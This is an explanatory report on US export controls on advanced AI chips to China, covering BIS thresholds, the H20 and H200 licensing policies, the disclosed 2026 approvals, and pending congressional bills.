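# US export controls on advanced AI chips to China, and the push for rules shared with allies

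## How export controls on AI chips work

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government license before selling the most powerful AI processors to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on civilian goods with military uses. BIS issued the first AI chip controls in October 2022 and has tightened, loosened and rewritten them since. As of December 2026, sellers still need a license to ship these chips to China. BIS judges each application on its merits for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, if the seller meets a list of conditions, and presumes it will refuse applications for more powerful chips.

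The stated purpose of the controls is military. When it expanded them in October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) argued that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve weapons design, speed up battlefield decisions and support cyberattacks, and that China wanted the chips to overtake the United States and its allies militarily. Whether the controls serve that purpose is disputed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), some would lift the controls to keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers, while others expect sales to fill gaps China cannot yet fill itself.

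### The chips and the firms behind them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training a model means multiplying the weights by data, measuring the error, adjusting the weights and repeating. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so AI chips, also called accelerators, can do thousands of them at once and finish far sooner than ordinary processors, which do a few at a time.

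Training an advanced AI model takes many chips. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule, which it never enforced, to control the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At its peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, one Nvidia H200 would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40 percent of their peak speed, finishing the training in three months would take about 32,000 H200s. Running the finished model for users, called inference, requires additional chips.

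The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the chips that the controls cover, but rely on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China's main AI chip designer is Huawei, whose Ascend chips are made largely by SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer.

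All of these factories depend on a small group of machine makers. ASML, in the Netherlands, dominates lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, and is the only maker of the newest extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. It has never delivered an EUV machine to China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States make machines that lay down, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. American equipment makers shipped $6.8 billion of machines to China in 2021 and $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, excluding sales through third countries. American firms also lead in chip design software. US rules can therefore affect almost every step of chipmaking, but so can the rules of a few other governments.

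### The path of a license

A company that wants to sell H200 chips to a Chinese cloud provider begins by classifying them. The Commerce Control List, the EAR's catalog of sensitive items, gives each type of item a code. Code 3A090 covers AI chips above certain performance thresholds, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Equipment that already has a code for another reason, such as encryption, gets a ".z" ending if it contains one of these chips. A seller therefore cannot avoid the control by building the chip into a server.

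Whether a chip needs a license also depends on its destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups: D:1 for national security concerns, D:4 for missile proliferation and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Since October 2023, exporting a covered chip to any country in those groups has required a license unless the country is also on a list of close partners. The requirement applied to about 40 countries before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). That month, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely places for diversion, meaning the resale of a legally sold chip to a buyer who has no license for it. BIS exempted chips for American-owned companies in those five countries if the seller files reports, according to the agency's summary of *Addressing Remote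 Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

BIS considers who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are shipped. Selling to a company in any country requires a license if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in China or another embargoed country. Exporters also need a license to knowingly supply military users or weapons programs, and since November 2026 they have needed one to supply data centers anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned firms. BIS publishes "red flags" that oblige a seller to ask questions, but the Congressional Research Service points out that a knowledge standard limits a firm's responsibility for what its customers do later.

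If the sale needs a license, BIS and other agencies judge the application by one of three standards. A presumption of approval means they grant the license unless they find a reason not to. This was the 2023 policy for most countries outside the embargoed group. A presumption of denial means they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, though BIS has made clear that approval is still possible. Case-by-case review means they start with no presumption either way.

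In January 2026, license applications to export the H200 to China moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the seller to certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. For each product, the total computing power the seller ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. The seller must also describe how the buyer screens remote users, and list those from China and several other countries. An independent American laboratory, working in the United States, must test a sample from every shipment. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to China still faces a presumption of denial.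 BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year.

BIS can also require a license by writing to a company directly, without changing the list. In spring 2025, it told Nvidia that exports of the H20 to China now required a license, although the chip was below every published threshold.

### Goods made abroad and buyers on a list

Many AI chips travel from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Asia without entering the United States. BIS regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam or KLA, so the rule can cover nearly all advanced chips.

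Huawei was the test case. In May 2020 BIS extended the rule to any firm, of any nationality, that used American technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei. TSMC, which made Huawei's chips in Taiwan, now needed US government permission to do so, and it stopped taking Huawei's orders. The rule's weakness was that a manufacturer knows only its direct customer. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei later got its Ascend chips made at TSMC by using other design firms as go-betweens.

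BIS has since put more of the burden on chip manufacturers. A manufacturer must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-center chip unless BIS has "approved" or "authorized" its designer, or the manufacturer can rebut the presumption in another way. The November 2026 rule narrowed those other ways. It also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. The rules hurt companies outside China too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

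The Entity List names foreign organizations that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and anyone who wants to send them controlled goods needs a license. In 2015 BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, for its work on supercomputers and related nuclear activities. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, went on selling to it until 2021. In July 2025 the company pleaded guilty, and the Congressional Research Service puts its penalties at about $213 million.

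Companies on the Entity List can still receive some US exports, and the restrictions vary by company. For SMIC, BIS restricts technology for the most advanced chips but requires no license for technology at the older 14-nanometer generation and above. For Huawei, it restricts 5G technology but not 4G. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to the two companies. A business can also escape the restrictions when a listed company sells it. In November 2020, Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium with Chinese government ties. BIS did not list the new company, and Honor resumed buying from American suppliers.

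### How BIS measures a chip

The thresholds in 3A090 rest on two quantities. Total processing performance (TPP) measures computing power. The definition starts from the multiply-accumulate operation, D = A × B + C, which is the basic step of AI arithmetic:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The performance formula includes a factor of 2 because chip makers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Their data sheets already include this doubling, so in practice the score is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Multiplying by bit length keeps a company from gaming the score through its choice of number format, since a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones has the same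 score in both formats. If the formats give different scores, the highest counts.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Only silicon with modern non-planar transistors counts toward the area, so a designer cannot dilute the result with cheap older silicon. With these measures, the October 2023 rule defines two classes of chip:

- 3A090.a: TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
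- 3A090.b: TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards, fall outside both classes if their TPP is below 4,800. For data-center chips in 3A090.b, the rule created an exception that let sellers ship if they notified BIS and the agency did not object within 25 days.

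The Bureau of Industry and Security added density to stop buyers from replacing one forbidden chip with several small ones. Three chips with a TPP of 1,700 each would together match an A100, but each would fall below the 4,800 threshold. If each measured 280 square millimeters, its density would be about 6.1 TPP per square millimeter, and 3A090.a would cover it.

Four Nvidia chips illustrate the calculation. The inputs are Nvidia's ratings and commonly reported chip areas, both rounded. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation.

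| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip-to-chip links (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 2,000 | 600 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 990 | 15,800 | 814 | 19 | 4,800 | 900 |
| B200 | 2,500 | 40,000 | 1,600 | 25 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

The H200 figure agrees with an estimate by the news site TechCrunch, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 TPP per chip.

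Three of the four chips fall under 3A090.a, two by a wide margin and the A100 narrowly. The H20 is in neither class, and the thresholds explain its unusual design. A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,400 avoids both classes only if its density is under 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon. A lithography machine can print a single piece of a little under 860 square millimeters, so a chip made in one piece must have a TPP below 2,400 to avoid both classes. Just below 2,400, the density limit is 3.2, and a chip with a TPP of 2,368 meets it if its area is larger than 740 square millimeters. Nvidia took the H100, the H200's predecessor, which has an area of 814 square millimeters, and cut down its computing cores until its TPP was 2,368. The resulting H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 but has about 15 percent of its computing power.

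A limit on computing power falls short here because Nvidia did not cut the H20's memory. To produce each word or piece of a word, a chip running a language model has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights fill 70 gigabytes, an H100 with 3,350 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth can read them about 48 times a second in the simplest setup, with one user and no shortcuts. The H20, with 4,000 gigabytes per second, can read them about 57 times. For this kind of work, the weakened H20 can outperform the H100, which BIS had banned. Training is different because it depends much more on raw computing power.

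Link speed between chips matters especially for training, because thousands of processors must exchange results at every step and slow links leave them idle. The October 2022 rule limited link speed. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and its computing power unchanged. A year later BIS dropped the link limit and added a test of performance density, which brought the A800 under the controls. Because the new rule didn't limit link speed, Nvidia could sell the H20 with full-speed links of 900 gigabytes per second.

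The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since partly closed the memory gap. In December 2024 it added HBM itself to the control list, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes, but that entry covers memory sold separately. Under the January 2026 policy, finished chips are eligible for case-by-case review only if they have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits and the B200 meets neither. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS named, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so the limits appear to be based on existing products. Sellers must report link speed, but the policy does not limit it.

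Limits on each chip also don't restrict how many chips a buyer can get. Nearly seven H20s match the computing power of one H200, and a determined buyer may accept the extra electricity, space and wiring they need. The cap on licensed sales, set at half the American volume, is an attempt to address this.

### Unilateral, plurilateral and multilateral control

The United States set these thresholds alone, which makes them unilateral controls. Under plurilateral controls, a few countries coordinate their rules, as the United States has tried to do with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment. Multilateral controls come from all members of a formal regime.

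The United States can impose controls quickly by acting alone, but foreign competitors may take the sales that American firms lose. During the comment period on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace those American firms no longer sold. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls that put US companies at a disadvantage.

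The Wassenaar Arrangement is the multilateral regime for dual-use goods, in which about forty states agree on common lists of arms and technology to control. In December 2005 its members adopted a new formula for computer performance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American law the following April. That formula, still in use, counts 64-bit arithmetic, the precision that scientific simulation needs. AI chips do most of their work at 16 bits or fewer, so the formula is a poor measure of their performance on AI tasks.

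The Wassenaar Arrangement is unlikely to adopt a version of the AI chip rules. It works by consensus, so any member can block a change, and Russia, which has been under heavy US export controls since 2022, is a member. The Arrangement's founding document also says it is not directed against any state, while the chip controls target China. Members usually revise the lists once a year, and BIS has defended moving quickly by arguing that even a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stock up on the equipment it meant to deny them.

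The Wassenaar Arrangement's membership is also a poor fit for controlling AI chips. The governments that matter most are those of the places that make the chips, the memory and the chipmaking machines, but Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's best chips, is not a member.

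## The 2024 restrictions and the rules before and after them

The United States imposed controls on AI chips in October 2022 without agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and BIS has changed them every year since. Until early 2025, most changes blocked ways that Chinese buyers had found around the earlier rules, such as buying redesigned chips, buying machines built outside the United States, or having a design firm place orders for Huawei. Since then the government has loosened some rules and tightened others, and it has weighed trade talks with Beijing and a share of Nvidia's revenue alongside security.

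### October 2022 and October 2023

The 2022 rule covered both AI chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security restated its reasons in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It was concerned about mass surveillance as well as military uses, and it included the machines because China could otherwise make the chips itself. The bureau also required American citizens and companies to get a license before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if the goods involved were not American.

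Nvidia got around the 2022 rule by slowing the links between chips, first in the A800 and then in the H800, a modified H100 with the same computing power for AI work. After BIS removed the link-speed condition in October 2023, both chips needed a license because their computing power exceeded the threshold.

In the same rule, BIS extended the license requirement to more countries because it feared that Chinese buyers would get chips through them. A companion rule extended the controls to more types of chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with the H20, which it sold in China throughout 2024.

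### April to November 2024

On April 4, 2024, BIS published corrections and clarifications to the October 2023 rules, many of them routine. For example, it made clear that a laptop containing a controlled AI chip needs a license for export to China, just as the chip does.

A change to the rules on parts for Chinese toolmakers was more substantial, but exporters were unsure how broadly it applied, and BIS rewrote it in December. Under the new wording, an exporter needs a license to supply a part on the control list if the part will end up in certain types of chipmaking machine that a Chinese-owned company is developing or producing. This applies even if a manufacturer in another country first builds the part into a larger component.

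In October 2024, TSMC told the Commerce Department that a chip it had made for another customer had turned up in a Huawei AI processor. In November, the department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made at 7 nanometers or below. The order also covered Chinese AI chip designers with no known tie to Huawei. Such a letter takes effect at once, without a public rule, but binds only the company that receives it. BIS needed a general rule to reach other manufacturers, and it issued one two months later.

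### The December 2024 package

On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued two rules, which it summarized in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The rules added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and put 140 more organizations on the Entity List.

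BIS said it had two objectives, to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to impair China's effort to build its own chip industry. The second objective is broader than keeping weapons from China's military. BIS defended it by pointing to Chinese policy, which treats self-sufficiency in chips as part of the plan to build a world-class military by 2049.

**Memory.** Chinese AI chips depended on imported HBM, so BIS required a license to send China any memory stack with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Bandwidth density is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area:

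- An HBM2 stack, a type from the late 2010s, moves 256 gigabytes per second and covers about 92 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.8.
- An HBM3 stack, two generations newer, moves up to 819 gigabytes per second from a slightly larger area, so its density is about 7.

BIS found that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. It set the limit on bandwidth density rather than bandwidth so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks.

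Because the control covers only memory sold separately, a Chinese company could still buy an H20 with HBM attached after December 2024. BIS presumes it will approve HBM sales to factories in China whose owners are based outside China and other embargoed countries, and presumes it will refuse the rest. It also created an exception for older stacks with a density below 3.3, as long as they go straight to a packaging plant, which joins memory to processors. If the company running the plant is not from the United States or one of its close partners, the finished chips must go back to the seller, who counts the stacks. If the count is off by more than 1 percent, the seller must stop and investigate, and must report to BIS within 60 days if it cannot explain the gap.

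**Equipment.** China could respond to the memory control by making its own HBM, and several of the new equipment controls cover steps in that process. To make the vertical connections that run through an HBM stack, a factory etches deep, narrow holes in the silicon. BIS placed controls on etching machines that can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometers a minute and with less than 2 percent variation. In the agency's view, older packaging processes do not need holes that deep, and mass production needs that speed and evenness.

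BIS also changed its definition of advanced memory. The definition matters because a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips needs a license for any American product it uses to make them. The old test set an 18-nanometer limit on the spacing of circuit lines, but manufacturers could fit in far more memory without crossing it by designing more compact cells or stacking them in layers. Under the new test, a memory chip is advanced if each cell covers less than 0.0019 square micrometers or if the chip stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. Stacking increases storage per square millimeter, so HBM now counts as advanced. BIS said the change was meant to prevent future workarounds and did not expect it to affect more factories at the time.

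**Machines made abroad.** BIS had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign chipmaking machines that relied on American technology or contained chips made with it, so it wrote two new foreign direct product rules to cover those sales. The equipment rule covers a list of advanced machines bound for China or another embargoed country, whoever the buyer is. The Footnote 5 rule covers a different, broader list, including less advanced machines, when the buyer is an Entity List company that BIS has marked with "Footnote 5" for its role in China's advanced chip production.

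A Taiwanese company that wants to sell an etching machine to a Footnote 5 factory in Shanghai must apply for a US license. The machine contains at least one chip, as nearly all modern equipment does, and BIS presumes that every chip in the world was made with the help of some American tool. The company must therefore assume that the machine is under US control. A Japanese company shipping the same machine from Japan would not need a license. BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, because their governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the legal power to control the equipment themselves. If the Japanese company shipped from a factory in Malaysia, it would need a US license only for a narrower group of tools. South Korea is not among the 33, but its companies also need licenses for fewer tools than Taiwanese companies do.

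A foreign product bound for China normally falls under US rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. BIS also removed the 25 percent allowance for the machines in the December rule, so a single American chip is enough to bring one under US rules.

The 140 additions to the Entity List included chip factories, Chinese toolmakers and investment companies. BIS allowed one listed company to keep buying equipment for older chips under a new exception. Its suppliers must notify BIS 45 days before each shipment and confirm every year that the factory is not using the equipment for advanced chips.

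BIS also addressed a way to evade the controls, in which a factory makes older chips in one building and advanced chips in another, then moves wafers between the two. If the buildings are physically connected, exporters must now treat them as a single advanced factory unless they can show otherwise. BIS clarified that software keys, the codes customers need to start or renew a program, require a license whenever the software does. A company added to the Entity List can therefore lose access to design software it already uses when its key expires.

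BIS maintained that its earlier equipment controls had been effective, but it justified the new ones by saying that Chinese companies had continued to buy the machines. The rule contains no estimate of how many they bought.

### The AI Diffusion framework

The Biden administration issued two more major rules in its last days in office, in January 2025. One of them, the foundry rule, extended the approach of the TSMC letter to all manufacturers of advanced chips by presuming that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip. A manufacturer can rebut this presumption by showing that the chip has few enough transistors. The original limit was 30 billion, compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, and a trusted manufacturer or packaging company had to vouch for the count. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), the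 rule also added a vetting form for customers, new reports to BIS and a second approved list for packaging companies.

The AI Diffusion framework extended license requirements for AI chips to the whole world to keep Chinese companies from getting computing power through third countries. Eighteen close partners could have bought chips freely. Most other countries would have been limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, with larger amounts for data center operators that met US security standards. China and other embargoed countries remained shut out.

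Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the framework. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it and would write a replacement. BIS argued that the framework would burden American companies with regulation and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS was not enforcing the framework but had still not removed it from the Code of Federal Regulations by mid-2026. The foundry rule remained in force.

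### The H20, April to November 2025

In April 2025, a month before it dropped the framework, the administration tightened the controls on China by requiring a license for the H20, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The order also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The published thresholds measured neither. Similar restrictions applied to AMD's MI308, another chip designed for the Chinese market.

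Nvidia and AMD had already built the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China* reported that AMD expected to lose about $800 million and put Nvidia's write-off at $5.5 billion. The Nvidia figure was the company's April forecast, and the charge it recorded was $4.5 billion.

The administration reversed itself in July. Nvidia announced that the government would grant licenses for the H20, and within hours AMD reported the same for the MI308. AMD applauded the administration's progress in trade negotiations in a statement to Tom's Hardware, which suggests the company saw the reversal as part of a trade deal rather than a new judgment about the chip's military value.

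In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. The Congressional Research Service raised two legal problems with taking a share of licensed chip sales. The Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports, and the export control statute forbids BIS to charge fees for considering or issuing licenses. Whether either provision applied would depend on how the government structured the payment.

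The deal brought in little money. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The H200 policy

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. BIS put the policy into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. The agency said the change was consistent with the need to maintain American technological superiority.

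A 25 percent tariff on the H200 and similar chips took effect the same day, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan for China must enter the United States first, where the government can collect a tariff on them as imports. This appears to address the constitutional problem, since the ban on taxing exports does not cover import duties. Critics could still argue that a tariff on goods that are only passing through is in effect an export tax. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns sellers that collecting the information they need before they can apply will also be a burden.

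To qualify, a chip must meet the limits on computing power and memory bandwidth and must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. A new chip that Nvidia designed for China to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20, would therefore not qualify.

The Bureau of Industry and Security caps a product's shipments to China at half its American volume, counting American shipments from the product's launch to the date of the application, so the allowance grows with American sales. A company that had shipped a million H200s in the United States could send up to 500,000 to China. The cap applies to each product separately and does not limit the total across products.

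**Testing.** The independent laboratory checks its samples for computing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. It must have no financial stake in anyone involved in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. The tests can catch a chip that is more powerful than its license describes, but they do not track where the chip goes afterward.

**Customer checks.** The seller must certify that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses, and that no military or Entity List user will get remote access. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to pass on AI models trained on the chips to customers not named in the license application. The seller must also describe the buyer's physical security. Most of this information comes from the Chinese buyer. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely,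 using "any methods it deems appropriate," but checking inside Chinese data centers would require access it may not get.

The policy also treats Chinese companies differently depending on where they put their chips. BIS reviews a Chinese cloud provider's application to buy H200s for a data center in Shanghai case by case, but applies a presumption of denial if the data center is in Singapore.

Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told four members of Congress in December 2026 that the Commerce Department had shared proposed license conditions with Nvidia early in the year. Nvidia passed them on to Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly Tencent and Baidu, which suggested edits, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee summary described in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Teter then joined a call with US agencies to present the Chinese companies'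 position. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits. The department said that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants, and that the final conditions were robust and protected national security.

### Approvals and shipments

Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February 2026. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler confirmed at a congressional hearing that Chinese firms had bought some. He gave no number but described "very few shipments" compared with the licenses BIS had granted, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from a think tank that opposes the sales.

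License applications are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control statute to release them. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* gives the exact figure as 879,868 for December 2025 through May 2026.

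This table combines the approvals for six buyers reported by Mathur and by The Straits Times in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | about 75,000 | about 75,000 | about 150,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | about 75,000 | 150,000 |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 0 | 75,000 |
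| Baidu | no breakdown | no breakdown | 43,000 |
| BYD | no breakdown | no breakdown | 4,000 |

The six companies account for about 522,000 chips, or 59 percent of the total. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have ties to the Chinese military. Being on the list does not by itself bar them from buying chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

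About 32,000 H200s can train a model using 10^26 operations in three months. If all 879,868 approved chips had arrived and all had been as powerful as an H200, they could have trained 27 such models at the same time.

The approvals do not show that the chips arrived. Mathur reports that the records list the orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DiDi as "not shipped." The volume cap could also have kept sellers from shipping everything they were licensed to sell. AMD's approvals for ByteDance, Tencent and DiDi come to about 225,000 chips. If these were all MI325Xs, AMD would have had to ship 450,000 MI325Xs to American customers before it could deliver all of them.

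Some H200s reached China, and not all the buyers were commercial. A Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist, according to Reuters reporting carried by Khaleej Times.

After Mast's release, Nvidia said that the licenses had come with "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. It continued to sell less advanced chips in the region, and Eastland reported for Bloomberg that these sales totaled $2.4 billion in the three months that ended in October. The company has nonetheless told investors to expect no revenue from China.

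### The bills in Congress

The records came out during a scandal at Nvidia. On October 29, 2026, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials regarded Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data center company Megaspeed, as a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Since 2024, US authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia chips to China. China denies that Alice Huang is a spy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her, resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board.

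The scandal strengthened both parties' demands for tighter controls. The Commerce Department acted first, with the November 2026 rule on rented computing power and foundry orders. Samsung and TSMC then held back some shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licenses, Korea JoongAng Daily reports.

In Congress, supporters of tighter controls turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. The House and Senate each write a version, and negotiators then agree on a common text. In July the House passed its version, which would authorize $1.15 trillion, by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures that might fail by themselves, but negotiators can still remove them. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support,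 got negotiators to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips.

This year's negotiators have agreed to include three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment from allied countries, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on December 3, 2026, and that the changes to the bills were minimal.

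As of December 5, 2026, none of the three bills is law. Negotiators have not released the final text of the defense bill, which the House and Senate must both pass before it goes to the president, and the administration can still press for changes. Trump has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips, but Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* reports that the chip measures could still lead to a confrontation with him. If the measures fail, stricter controls are likely to be a priority for the new Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027.

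## The case for keeping advanced chips out of China

The three chip bills in the 2026 defense package have sponsors from both parties, and the thinking behind them dates from the Biden administration's first AI chip controls. In September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued those controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. For advanced chips, he argued, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible."

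Supporters of strict controls argue for that lead in five steps:

1. A country with more computing power can develop better AI faster.
2. China cannot make enough advanced chips to meet its own needs.
3. Advanced AI has military, intelligence and cyber uses.
4. The United States cannot keep chips sold to Chinese companies out of the hands of the Chinese military.
5. Each advanced chip sold to China therefore narrows the American lead in a technology that affects national security.

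In principle, evidence can settle the claims about computing power and Chinese factories. The rest of the argument mixes facts with judgments, mainly about how much risk to accept.

### Computing power and Chinese factories

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, calls China's shortage of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States in AI. Supporters of the controls often cite Chinese researchers on this point. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20 percent at most, mainly because of the shortage. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the controls, quotes a Chinese estimate that the American advantage in computing power may be "one to two orders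 of magnitude," or 10 to 100 times. These researchers know what limits their work, but their employers also want to buy American chips, which gives the researchers a reason to stress the shortage.

According to California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*, Chris McGuire, the Council on Foreign Relations analyst who questioned the H200 approvals, forecast that China's gap with the United States would widen each year even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. He expected chips made outside China to improve faster than Huawei could add volume. How far the shortage has slowed Chinese AI is disputed.

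If China's own output is that small, American sales could add a lot to its supply. Khawam calculated in March 2026 that the cap on licensed sales would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. Buying all of them would have roughly tripled China's supply of new AI chips. BIS later approved almost that many, though few seem to have shipped.

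### Military uses and civilian buyers

AI has many military uses, but not all of them need large numbers of advanced chips. A model that recognizes vehicles in drone footage can be small enough to run on a chip far below the US thresholds. The argument for export controls is stronger for uses that need the largest models, and supporters increasingly point to cyberattacks. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, former State Department official David Feith said that Anthropic's Mythos model had shown both the risks and the opportunities of advanced AI in cyber operations (Feith 2026). A general-purpose model that is very good at programming is also good at finding flaws in other people's software, so a country does not need a separate military project to gain that ability.

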